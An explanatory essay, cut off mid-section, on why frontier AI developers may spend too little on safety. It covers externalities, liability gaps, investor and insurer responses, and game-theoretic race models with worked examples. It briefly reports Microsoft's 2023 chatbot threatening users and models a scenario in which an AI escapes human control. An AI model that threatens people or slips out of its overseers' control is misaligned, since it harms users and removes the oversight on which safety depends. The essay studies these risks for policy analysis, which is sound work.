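# Weak industry incentives for AI safety investment and their effect on biosecurity, authoritarian and job-displacement risks

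## What safety investment is, and the argument that developers make too little of it

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States and DeepSeek and Moonshot in China, train the most capable AI models. People who work on AI policy call them frontier developers because their models are at or near the highest level of general capability yet reached. A frontier developer pays to make its models safe, but much of the harm an unsafe model might do would fall on people who neither built nor bought it. A developer that slows down to be careful may also lose ground to a rival that does not. Economists, AI researchers and some of the developers' own staff have argued from these two points that the industry invests too little in safety. If they are right, the shortfall could worsen other dangers, including biological attacks and accidents, the growth of authoritarian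 power, and the loss of jobs.

Google and Meta earn most of their revenue from advertising, but developers that specialise in AI, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, earn theirs mostly by selling access to their models. Customers pay either a subscription or a fee for each token (a fragment of text, often shorter than a word) that the model reads or writes. OpenAI's sales were running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus Anthropic published before selling shares, Mowshowitz (2026) put the company's third-quarter sales at $16.8 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, or about twelve years of sales at the third-quarter pace.

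Plans of that size need outside capital as well as sales. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November 2026 in the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Earlier that month, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) described a smaller private round. Investors at these prices are paying for future growth, which gives a developer good reason to care about when it makes its next release.

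A developer may legally pursue goals other than profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires such a company to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and against a stated mission, which for Anthropic is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

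### What a developer can spend on safety

Safety investment is the money, staff, computing power and time that a developer puts into making an AI system less likely to cause harm. Before release, most of it goes into testing and safeguards. Testers measure what a model can do, and some attack it as an adversary would, which is called red-teaming. Safeguards make a model harder to misuse. For example, the developer may train it to refuse dangerous requests, or run a separate filter that blocks harmful questions and answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international expert panel's review for governments, rates filters as very effective against accidents and misuse, but notes that they use extra computing power and that some attacks get past them.

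A developer can also spend on guarding the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the filters. A longer-term expense is alignment research, which studies how to make a model pursue the aims its makers intend and how to tell whether it does. After release, the developer can use staff and software to monitor for signs of malicious use and close accounts, and can have an independent reviewer audit the model or the company's procedures.

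Safety work can also delay a release. A developer that holds back a finished model for two more months of testing may spend very little, but it loses two months of sales and perhaps its lead. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, count this loss of position as a cost of responsible development, alongside the direct expense. They also count weaker performance, as when a self-driving car has to stay below a certain speed, and lost revenue, as when a company declines to build a facial recognition system because it could undermine civil liberties.

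No accounting standard separates these costs from the rest of a developer's budget, and some are hard to separate. Training a model on human ratings of its answers makes it both more helpful and less harmful, so a company could book the whole expense as either product development or safety. Research staff are easier to count. The Center for AI Safety, an American research nonprofit, recommends that developers put a large share of their resources into safety research, for example 30% of research staff.

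### Safety for customers and safety for everyone else

Customers already pay for some safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, considers competing travel agencies that use a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The agency will therefore pay more for a model that avoids such mistakes, and the developer earns back some of what it spent on preventing them. In Tsoy's model, the developer can still invest less than would be best for the market as a whole, because its fees do not capture the full benefit of that investment. The analysis covers only everyday errors and excludes catastrophic risks.

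Other safety spending protects people who are not customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a system that helps someone make intimate images of a real person without that person's consent. The harm falls on the person depicted, not on the customer who wanted the images. Someone seeking help with a pathogen would likewise see a strong safeguard as a defect in the product.

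Economists call a harm of this sort an externality, which is an effect of a decision, good or bad, that falls on someone other than the person or company that makes it. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault. The driver chose the car and may choose another make next time, but a pedestrian in front of it has no such influence over the manufacturer.

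The argument that developers underinvest is mainly about safety for people other than the developer and its customers. A developer that cared only about its customers would still give other people some protection, because one measure can serve both groups. For example, training a model to resist manipulation keeps a bank's chatbot from embarrassing the bank, and the same training may stop someone from extracting instructions for a toxin. As Askell and colleagues point out, a disaster large enough to hurt the developer or its customers is also not wholly external, though a company may still give it too little weight.

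### Races, commitments and frameworks

In this literature, a race is a contest in which a large part of the reward comes from arriving before rivals. The Center for AI Safety cites the 2023 launch of Microsoft's AI search engine, when the chief executive, Satya Nadella, said, "A race starts today." Within days, the company's chatbot was threatening users. A race can also continue indefinitely, with developers competing to stay ahead.

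A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law obliges a developer to make or keep. In its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, OpenAI promised that if another project with good values and a concern for safety came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. AGI means roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Leading developers made a broader set of promises at the White House in 2023.

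Many developers have since published frontier safety frameworks, which name dangerous capabilities and set out what the company will do when a model reaches them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, which covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the "High" level in one of these areas requires security controls and safeguards. At "Critical", OpenAI is to halt further development until its protections meet a stricter standard. These frameworks began as voluntary commitments, but a California law, SB 53, now sets transparency requirements for them.

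### The argument in six premises

Put in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. Much of the harm that unsafe AI could cause would fall on people other than the developer.
2. Safety investment therefore returns less to the developer than it returns to society.
3. Rivalry raises the price of care, because time and computing power spent on safety may let a competitor get ahead.
4. So developers invest less in safety than would be best for society.
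5. The shortfall makes particular harms likelier or larger.
6. Voluntary commitments do not close the gap.

The level of safety spending that is best for society is the one at which another dollar would prevent only a dollar's worth of harm, counting everyone's losses. Below that level, society would gain from more spending even after paying for it. Above it, more spending could still make AI safer, but it would cost more than the harm it prevented.

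Even a developer with no competitors would have reason to invest too little in safety, because it does not pay for all the harms it may cause. Competition makes the shortfall larger and harder to fix, since a developer that wants to be more careful may fall behind if it acts alone. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but treats slowing development as something the whole industry would have to do together.

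### Where the argument came from

Economists were modelling races for patents by the late 1970s. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) traces models of AI races back to that work through a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the value of arriving first weakens the incentive to be safe. OpenAI raised the same concern in its 2018 Charter, writing that it feared late-stage AGI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025).

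The 2019 paper by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were all working at OpenAI when they wrote it, is an early full statement of the argument. Companies ordinarily make safe products because customers prefer them, courts award damages and regulators impose fines. AI companies have the same reasons, they argue, but in a weaker form. Competition could weaken them further and produce a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all took care, yet each has reason to take less. They ask why drug companies, which also profit from speed, do not keep cutting safety to get ahead of each other. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure have together raised the minimum level of safety in that industry.

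Their assumption that companies care only about profit was a deliberate worst case, which they did not find plausible as a description. They also allowed that being first may bring no great advantage in AI, since late entrants to a market often do better, and they left open whether an AI race would produce a collective action problem at all. They did not regard voluntary cooperation as hopeless, and much of the paper is about how to achieve it. As a fairly successful case, they cited the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators inspect one another. They suggested that it may have worked better than the chemical industry's equivalent because a government regulator backs it.

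Later writers have mostly kept the reasoning and added to the list of consequences. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, class competitive pressure and corporate indifference as "risk amplifiers", conditions that make every other danger from AI more likely and more severe. The Center for AI Safety lists corporate competition alongside engineered pandemics, oppressive surveillance and mass unemployment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the argument more cautiously, as a point about market failures, stating that companies "may not be sufficiently incentivised" to reduce harms to third parties.

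### What evidence each premise needs

Records of past incidents help show how much of the loss from common harms falls on people other than the developer. For catastrophes that have not happened, the evidence has to come from what courts could make a developer pay and what insurers would cover. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus contains little about the risks to everyone else. But a prospectus exists to inform investors, so the omission is poor evidence of what the company does about risks to the public.

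Showing that safety returns less to the developer than to society requires comparing their returns from the same safety measure. The developer's return consists of extra sales, a better reputation, and the lawsuits and fines it avoids, while society's includes all the harm the measure prevents. Liability law strongly affects the gap, because the two returns would be much closer if developers had to pay for every harm they caused.

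Mathematical models can show that rivalry could make developers less careful, but only records of testing times, release dates and lost customers, or testimony from inside the companies, can show that it has. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats the struggle of loss-making firms to survive as a second pressure, which adds to that of competition and pushes care over extreme risks further below the efficient level. This second pressure should be weaker at a developer with ample cash.

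A shortfall in safety investment is the difference between what developers spend and what would be best, and outsiders cannot measure either amount precisely. The best amount depends on how likely one thinks a disaster is and how bad it would be. To show that developers invest too little, it may be enough to find specific measures that cost little and would prevent a good deal of harm, but that developers have not taken.

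Evidence that underinvestment in safety leads to a particular harm has to connect a missing safety measure to that harm. For biosecurity, this means identifying a safeguard that a developer left out and an attacker it would have stopped. Authoritarian power and job displacement each need separate evidence, because a measure that stops a biological attacker may do nothing for a clerk whose employer has automated the work.

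Assessing the claim about voluntary commitments requires a record of which promises developers have kept. It also requires an estimate of what they would have done without the promises, since a company can easily keep a promise to do what it was going to do anyway.

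## Why a single developer may spend too little on safety

Suppose a developer has no competitors and cares only about profit. It can buy a safety measure for $10 million a year that cuts the yearly chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%. An accident would cost the developer $500 million and other people $5 billion. On average, the measure would save the developer 1% of $500 million, or $5 million a year, which is less than the price, so the developer doesn't buy it. Society as a whole would save 1% of $5.5 billion, or $55 million a year, and would be $45 million a year better off after paying for the measure.

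A law that made the developer pay for everyone's losses would change the decision. An accident would then cost the developer 5,500, so the measure would save it 55 a year on average, at a cost of 10.

But a company cannot pay more than it has. If the developer has only 800 to lose, the measure saves it 8 a year, however much a court might award, so it declines again. Legal scholars call such a company judgment-proof. A company with 1,200 to lose would buy this measure but might refuse the next one. Suppose a second measure costs 40 a year and removes the remaining 1% chance of an accident. It would again save society 55 a year, but it would save the company only 12.

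The largest developers could pay for most accidents. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion on hand, although it has promised far more than that to its computing suppliers. But a pandemic can cost trillions, and smaller developers have much less money. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* adds that a company may expect the government to rescue it after a disaster, which also reduces the loss it expects to bear.

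### Where liability falls short

A developer pays damages only if victims sue and win. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. If a fraudster uses AI to take $20 each from a million people, few of them will hire a lawyer. If an attacker consulted several models, the victims may never learn which one helped. If victims in the earlier example could prove their case only one time in twenty, even a developer with ample money would expect an accident to cost it 500 plus a twentieth of 5,000, or 750. The safety measure would then save it 7.5 a year, less than the 10 it costs.

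Victims who can identify the model may still struggle to prove negligence (a failure to take reasonable care). *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, may cause harm in ways that a developer could not easily have predicted. A developer might also argue that a user caused the harm by jailbreaking the model (tricking it into ignoring its safeguards). The paper would allow this defence only when the jailbreak was sophisticated, because otherwise a developer could leave its safeguards weak and blame whoever got past them. If courts agreed, developers would have a direct reason to make their models harder to jailbreak.

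A developer may also misjudge the risk. The chance of going ten years without an accident is about 82% if the yearly risk is 2% and about 90% if it is 1%, so a developer would learn very little from an accident-free decade about which risk it was running. A developer that believed its risk was a tenth of the true figure would value the measure at 5.5 a year even under full liability, and would turn it down.

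*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* gives reasons to expect this kind of mistake in frontier AI, a young industry with many venture-backed companies and optimistic founders. One reason is the winner's curse. When several companies estimate the same danger, the one most willing to go ahead has often underestimated it. Developers know that disasters are possible. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But a company can take such a risk seriously and still have little idea how likely it is.

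Safety research would be underfunded even if every developer knew its risks and paid for all its own accidents. Once a developer publishes a better way to train models to refuse dangerous requests, other developers can copy it cheaply. Suppose a research project costs $10 million and would save each of five developers $4 million. Together they would save $20 million, but none of them would fund the project alone. Liability does not solve this, because each developer pays only for accidents involving its own models. A developer could keep its results secret, but then its competitors' models would stay less safe than they could be. Developers also have to pay for research in advance, and a small developer has fewer sales to spread the cost over.

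### Tsoy's model of everyday errors

Everyday errors are different, because much of the harm falls on the developer's own customers. Courts have punished lawyers for filing briefs with citations that AI invented. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) describes a $5,000 fine in New York, a California judge who struck briefs from the record, and a Utah law firm that dismissed the clerk who had prepared its filing. One lawyer promised not to use ChatGPT again without checking its output.

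Tsoy works out how much of what customers would pay to avoid such mistakes reaches the developer. In the model, one provider supplies an AI system to several competing client firms, such as travel agencies, and only the clients pay for accidents. They make their decisions in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety data to train the system on.
2. Each client bargains separately with the provider over the fee.
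3. Each client decides how much safety training to add, using data of its own.
4. The clients decide how much to produce.

A client's cost for each unit it produces is a + b/n^β, where n is the total amount of safety data behind the client's version of the system and a is the cost that would remain if the system had perfect training. The term b/n^β is the extra cost of accidents that more data could prevent. Its size depends on b, and β sets how fast it falls as data is added. For example, if a is 10, b is 8 and β is ½, the client's cost is 14 with 4 units of data, 12 with 16 units and 11 with 64. Halving the extra cost in this example takes four times as much data, so at some point more data is not worth buying.

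A client's own data count in full towards n. The provider's data are less relevant to any one client's business, so x units of them count as only x^ρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1.

Tsoy solves the model backwards, starting with the clients' output. A client adds safety data until another unit would save it no more than the unit costs. If λ is the price of a unit and A measures how much the client gains from a fall in its costs, it stops when

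n = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

If the provider's data already amount to this much, the client adds none. Otherwise it makes up the difference.

Because the clients compete, A is larger than the gain to the industry as a whole. A travel agency with lower costs can win bookings from other agencies, and it counts those bookings as a gain although the industry has gained nothing. With five clients whose services are halfway between unrelated and identical, Tsoy's formulas imply that each client values a cut in its costs at 2.3 times what the cut adds to the whole industry's profit. With β at ½, the result is about 76% more safety data than would maximise that profit. Once the benefit to consumers is also counted, this amount is slightly too little, but it would be too much if the services were much more alike. Stronger competition does not always lead to more safety data, though, because it also cuts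 the clients' profits and leaves them less to invest.

The provider, by contrast, spends too little because it pays for safety training before it negotiates fees with clients. If the two sides have equal bargaining power and the fee is a flat subscription, the provider gets half of the clients' gain but bears all of the cost. With ρ at ½, it collects only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry, as long as clients are still adding their own. Clients would be better off jointly paying the provider to collect more, but each negotiates alone.

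That figure overstates the safety problem. As long as the clients are still adding data, they make up for whatever the provider leaves out, so accidents don't become more common. The industry wastes money, however, because several firms each do training that the provider could have done once. Accidents become more common only if the best plan would have the provider supply more data than the clients would ever add themselves.

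Tsoy also considers a market with several providers, where competition lowers fees but does not change safety investment if switching providers is costly. Shifting part of the clients' existing liability to the provider does not change investment either, because the provider raises fees to cover the cost. Adding new liability raises investment if training can prevent most of the accidents it covers. Otherwise, it mainly reduces profits and may reduce investment.

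Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophes, and its clients care about an accident only if it damages their reputation or brings a penalty. A travel agency has little reason to pay extra for a chatbot that refuses to help make a toxin.

### Customers and investors

Business customers can affect a developer's fortunes. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI in June and gave most of the credit to its early focus on selling to businesses, though it did not say that those businesses came for safety. InterCapital, an investment firm, says that reliability and a steady flow of published safety research help Anthropic sell to regulated industries. An investment firm's profile of a company about to sell shares is weak evidence, but if it is right, safety research that competitors can copy may partly pay for itself by attracting customers.

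*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that the companies' share prices fell. Small companies lost more than large ones, and recent failures did more damage than earlier ones. Accuracy failures lowered share prices more than safety, privacy or fairness failures did. This is consistent with the idea that share prices fall most when a company lets down its own customers.

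*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports a much larger effect, with an average short-term loss of 21% beyond what market movements would explain. But it covers only five American firms, and one or two bad cases could account for most of that average. The wider financial industry lost 0.13% over three days, so one company's mistake may also cause its competitors small losses. A developer that thinks only of its own shareholders would ignore those losses too.

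Cybersecurity offers a larger sample of serious incidents. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incident Disclosures* (2025) found an average fall of 3.07% across 54 incidents that companies disclosed as material, meaning important to investors. The same percentage of OpenAI's recent $1.25 trillion valuation would be about $38 billion, a strong reason to avoid an accident. OpenAI's actual loss might well be smaller, because large companies in the study by Song and colleagues lost proportionally less than small ones.

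Investors may also react before anything has gone wrong. *The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026) compared companies after ChatGPT's release in 2022. Over two weeks, companies with low ratings for environmental, social and governance practices did 4 percentage points worse than those with high ratings. The gap came mainly from the social ratings, especially for data privacy and security. Investors seem to have expected badly run companies to have more trouble with AI, though much of that trouble would involve the companies' own customers.

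Investors seem less concerned about deliberate misuse. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) used 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles to track news about four kinds of AI risk, then tested whether shares that were more sensitive to each kind of news earned different returns. Sensitivity to misinformation news made a reliable difference, but sensitivity to news about malicious use or the other two risks did not. Misinformation news peaked mostly around developments in AI policy, such as the passage of the EU's AI Act. However, this method detects only risks that investors cannot avoid by owning shares in many companies, so it would miss the danger of a disaster at a single developer even if that developer's shareholders took it very seriously.

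All these studies cover listed companies, most of which use AI but do not build frontier models. OpenAI is still private, and Anthropic has been listed only since November 2026. The studies also do not measure how many customers a frontier developer loses after an incident.

### Insurers and courts

An insurer could do some of a regulator's work by inspecting a developer, charging more for risky practices or refusing cover. But insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else pays for part of the loss. Economists call this moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concludes that insurers could reduce harm from frontier AI overall, particularly from catastrophes, but that this is unlikely unless governments step in. Its preferred policy would require a few major developers to buy catastrophe cover from a specialised insurer, ideally one that they own jointly.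 A developer could not use an insurer that it alone owned. Cristian Trout, who wrote the paper, works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.

At present, insurers are moving away from covering AI risks. In July 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported that insurers seemed to be preparing to exclude these risks from their policies. By November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) found that such exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that policyholders often had not checked for them. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) warns mainly about the effect on businesses that want to use AI.

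Excluding AI from insurance could either improve or weaken safety. A business without cover must pay for AI accidents itself, so it may press its provider harder for a reliable model. But an insurer that excludes AI has no reason to inspect how anyone uses it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), Anthropic's prospectus says that catastrophic losses could be beyond insurers' expertise as well as their capacity.

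Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The company has also promised to cover other parties' losses without any upper limit (uncapped indemnities). The settlement is only about 1% of Anthropic's cash, but it is enough to make any developer think harder about where its training data come from. Victims of an attack planned with an AI model would usually have a harder case to prove than the copyright owners, who could identify the company and the works it had copied.

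### Does an externality prove underinvestment?

An externality does not by itself prove that a developer spends too little on safety. If an accident in the opening example cost the developer 1,500 instead of 500, the safety measure would save it 15 a year. The developer would then buy the measure out of self-interest, even though strangers would still bear 5,000 of the loss. Damage to its reputation could plausibly raise the developer's loss to that level.

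The developer's motives could have the same effect. If it gave other people's losses a fifth of the weight of its own, it would value the measure at 15 a year and adopt it. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation allows it to weigh other people's interests, and Mowshowitz thinks its prospectus understates how much it is willing to pay for safety.

However, there is usually another safety measure to consider, and each further measure tends to cost more for the protection it gives. A developer that bears only part of the loss will buy the cheap measures and stop too soon. In the opening example, it would pay up to 5 for a one-point cut in risk, while society would want it to pay up to 55. The developer would therefore skip any such measure priced between 5 and 55, even though it should buy it. This reasoning does not show how many such measures exist, so the shortfall could be large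 or trivial.

AI also brings benefits that its developer is never paid for. If extra testing delays a model that would have helped doctors, the loss to patients counts against that testing, so the best amount of safety spending is lower than it first appears. This is a fair objection to long delays, but it applies much less to better protection for a model's weights, because that protection need not delay anyone's treatment.

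Another objection is that a developer's owners and staff have a strong reason to prevent a disaster large enough to threaten humanity, because it would threaten them too. But they also stand to become very rich if things go well, unlike most of the people they put at risk. Their own safety may still be reason enough to avoid a danger they can see clearly. If so, the main problem is ignorance, and better research into the risks would help more than heavier liability. But research also costs money, and a developer that will not have to pay for an accident has less reason to find out how likely one is.

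## How a race between developers changes the choice

A developer with no competitors can spend an extra year on safety and still collect the whole reward, but a developer with a rival may lose the reward altogether if it takes that year. A simple game shows how much this can matter.

Two developers compete to build the same powerful system, and the winner gets a prize worth 100. Each can be careful or fast. If they make the same choice, each wins half the time, but a fast developer beats a careful one 80% of the time. The chance of a catastrophe is 5% if both are careful, 15% if one is fast and 25% if both are fast. A catastrophe destroys the prize, and each developer loses another 20, whoever caused it.

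If both are careful, each has a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe and then an even chance of the prize, which is worth 47.5. Subtracting 5% of 20 leaves 46.5. The same sum for the other cases gives a developer these payoffs:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer is careful | 46.5 | 14 |
| Developer is fast | 65 | 32.5 |

A developer gains 18.5 more by going fast, whatever its rival does. Both therefore go fast, and each ends up with 32.5, when it could have had 46.5 if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The race leaves both developers worse off by their own reckoning and exposes the public to five times the risk.

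Without the rival, the same developer would be careful. It would win the prize unless a catastrophe happened, so care would be worth 94 to it and speed 82.

The result depends on the numbers, though. Going fast adds 10 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe and 20.5 to the developer's expected prize money, so care becomes the better choice once a catastrophe would cost the developer more than 205, about twice the prize. Strict liability could raise the cost that far, but only for a company with that much to lose. Care is also the better choice if speed brings little advantage. If a fast developer beat a careful one only 55% of the time, it would earn 43.75 against a careful rival, less than the 46.5 it would earn by being careful too. The break-even point is about 58%. Askell and colleagues left open how much being first is worth in AI, which in this game can determine whether developers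 race at all.

### More rivals and more hostile ones

Real developers can choose how careful to be, and they have more than one competitor. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) includes both features in an early formal model of an AI race. Each of n teams picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety), and each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability equal to the winning team's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

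A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is large, the teams differ so much in ability that dropping precautions seldom changes who wins.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If it cuts its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than letting a rival win, so the gain is εse/µ. The cost is an extra chance ε of disaster, which matters only if the team wins, and it wins one time in n. The gain equals the cost when

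s = µ/(en),

and teams choose complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With µ at 2 and e at 1, two teams take every precaution, but five teams choose a safety level of only 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity between the five cuts that chance to 20%. OpenAI's promise in its Charter to help a safety-minded rival that was close to AGI was, in these terms, an attempt to lower e.

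In this model, the only drawback of safety is that it slows development. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) assume that safety also uses money and computing power. Each firm divides these limited resources between safety and speed, and more speed improves its chance of reaching AGI first. If the same total is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

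Once there are enough firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. The same thing can happen in the two-developer game. If each developer lost 180 in a catastrophe instead of 20, two fast developers would each expect to lose 7.5. Both would be better off if nobody built the system, but a developer that turned careful on its own would expect to lose 10, so it stays fast. Dziuda gives the same reason in a quote published by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the economists work. She says a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This would explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology and ask for regulation while spending billions to build it. A rule that also bound their rivals could be in their interest.

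Limits on resources, such as a cap on computing power, can backfire. In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, they put enough of the extra resources into safety to make AGI less dangerous when it arrives, so a cap would make it more dangerous. When there are many firms, extra resources increase the danger and a cap reduces it. Nobody knows whether today's handful of frontier developers counts as few or many, because the threshold depends on how large they think the prize and the danger are.

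### Three developers and a common rule

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how much faster racing developers might advance AI than a common rule would allow. The model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each spend 5% of their computing power on safety research and choose how to divide the rest between making their AI models more capable and serving customers. If any developer's AI escapes human control, all three companies lose their stakes.

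Delay gives safety researchers longer to learn before each new level of capability, but it also means the world spends longer with the dangerous systems it already has. Gan calls the net benefit of one more month of delay the "value of a month". A value of 1% means that the extra month lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.01, where the cumulative hazard is the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period.

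If a common rule slowed all three developers together, none would lose its place, and the only cost would be that profits came later. Gan puts that cost at 0.25% a month, so the rule should keep slowing development as long as another month is worth more than that. A developer deciding for itself accepts another month only if it is worth at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of developers, r is the 0.25% cost of waiting, π is the prize's share of the industry's value (one half), and κ measures how much the prize depends on arriving early. The first term is 0.75%, three times the common rule's figure, because a developer's speed endangers three companies but the developer counts only the danger to itself. The second term is 7.5%, because a developer that waits gives its rivals a better chance of winning the prize. The two terms add up to about 8.3%, or 33 times what the common rule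 requires.

The value Gan uses for κ does not describe a winner-take-all race. A developer a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals would win the prize 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three were level. The results are still far apart:

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
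| Three developers, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

A race between developers reduces the benefit of safety spending. If every developer had to put 25% of its computing power into safety research instead of 5%, the risk in a race would fall from 75% to 53.6%. Developers would offset part of this gain by putting all their remaining computing power into capability. Under a common rule on speed, the same safety spending would reduce the risk to 4.1%. For this reason, Gan expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary September 2026 agreement on safety controls and audits, to lower risk without slowing the race.

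The 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not measurements. Gan also assumes that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability, and chooses the value of κ that produces this split. Because the model assumes a race, it can show how strongly the prize would have to motivate developers if they were racing, but not whether they are.

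With a starting risk of 25% instead of 75%, a common rule still cuts the risk to 3.8%, but the prize matters less. Making the prize unrelated to speed would achieve 69% of the common rule's reduction in risk, compared with 91% in the main case. The 91% also depends on the order of the steps. If developers first took account of all the danger their own research added, the risk would fall from 75% to 33%, and making the prize unrelated to speed would then account for only 39% of the common rule's reduction.

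Gan's method stops working if the chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race is below about 12%, because the danger is then so small that developers would devote more than half their computing power to capability even with no prize to win. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates between 5% and 10%, but they do not assume a full-speed race, so the figures are not directly comparable. The common rule also serves only the developers' joint interests, so the best pace for the public could be slower or faster.

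### When one developer holds back alone

In the two-developer game, a developer that commits to care cuts the risk from 25% to 15%, half the reduction that two careful developers would achieve. Its payoff falls from 32.5 to 14, while its rival's rises to 65, and the rival has no reason to slow down.

Gan's developers respond only a little when a rival slows down. If one slows to the pace a common rule would set, the other two cut the share of computing power they use for capability from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as the common rule would bring. A milder slowdown, to 10%, hardly changes what the rivals do.

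When one developer drops back, its rivals might even speed up. Each of them becomes more likely to win. If the prize is very large, they have more to lose from a catastrophe and less to gain from a bigger lead, so they ease off. If the prize is small, they may push harder, because a month's lead matters more between two close rivals than among three. With three developers, the response changes direction when the prize is worth three times what each company would keep anyway. Gan's main case assumes a prize of exactly that size.

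Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. In their model, a company that can convince its rivals that it will go slowly and invest in safety gives them reason to slow down too, which can leave everyone better off. The promise must be credible, because rivals would not change their expectations if the company could quietly drop it. But Gan's developer is also bound by its decision, so credibility cannot explain the whole disagreement. The models differ on whether a rival gains more or less from speed once one competitor has slowed down, and no one has measured that in the AI industry.

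A common rule needs some means of catching and punishing developers who break it, because each developer has the most to gain from speeding up when the others are all going slowly. An agreement between rivals on how fast to develop their products may also violate competition law.

### Can danger end a race?

In all these models, developers make their choice once, but real developers can watch each other and change course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can speed up, slow down or stop at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate g, where the firms' top speed is 1. Disaster is possible only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, and it would end both firms' profits. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at a rate β as its rival's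 capability rises.

The firms can race at top speed, or they can pace themselves by staying level with safety. Which they do depends on how dangerous racing is:

- If the danger is below (1 − g)(α − β), they race. The extra profit growth is worth the risk even when both firms have it.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, they cannot both go on racing forever. A leader would do better to slow down for a while, even beside a rival that never slowed.
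- In between, both racing and pacing are stable.

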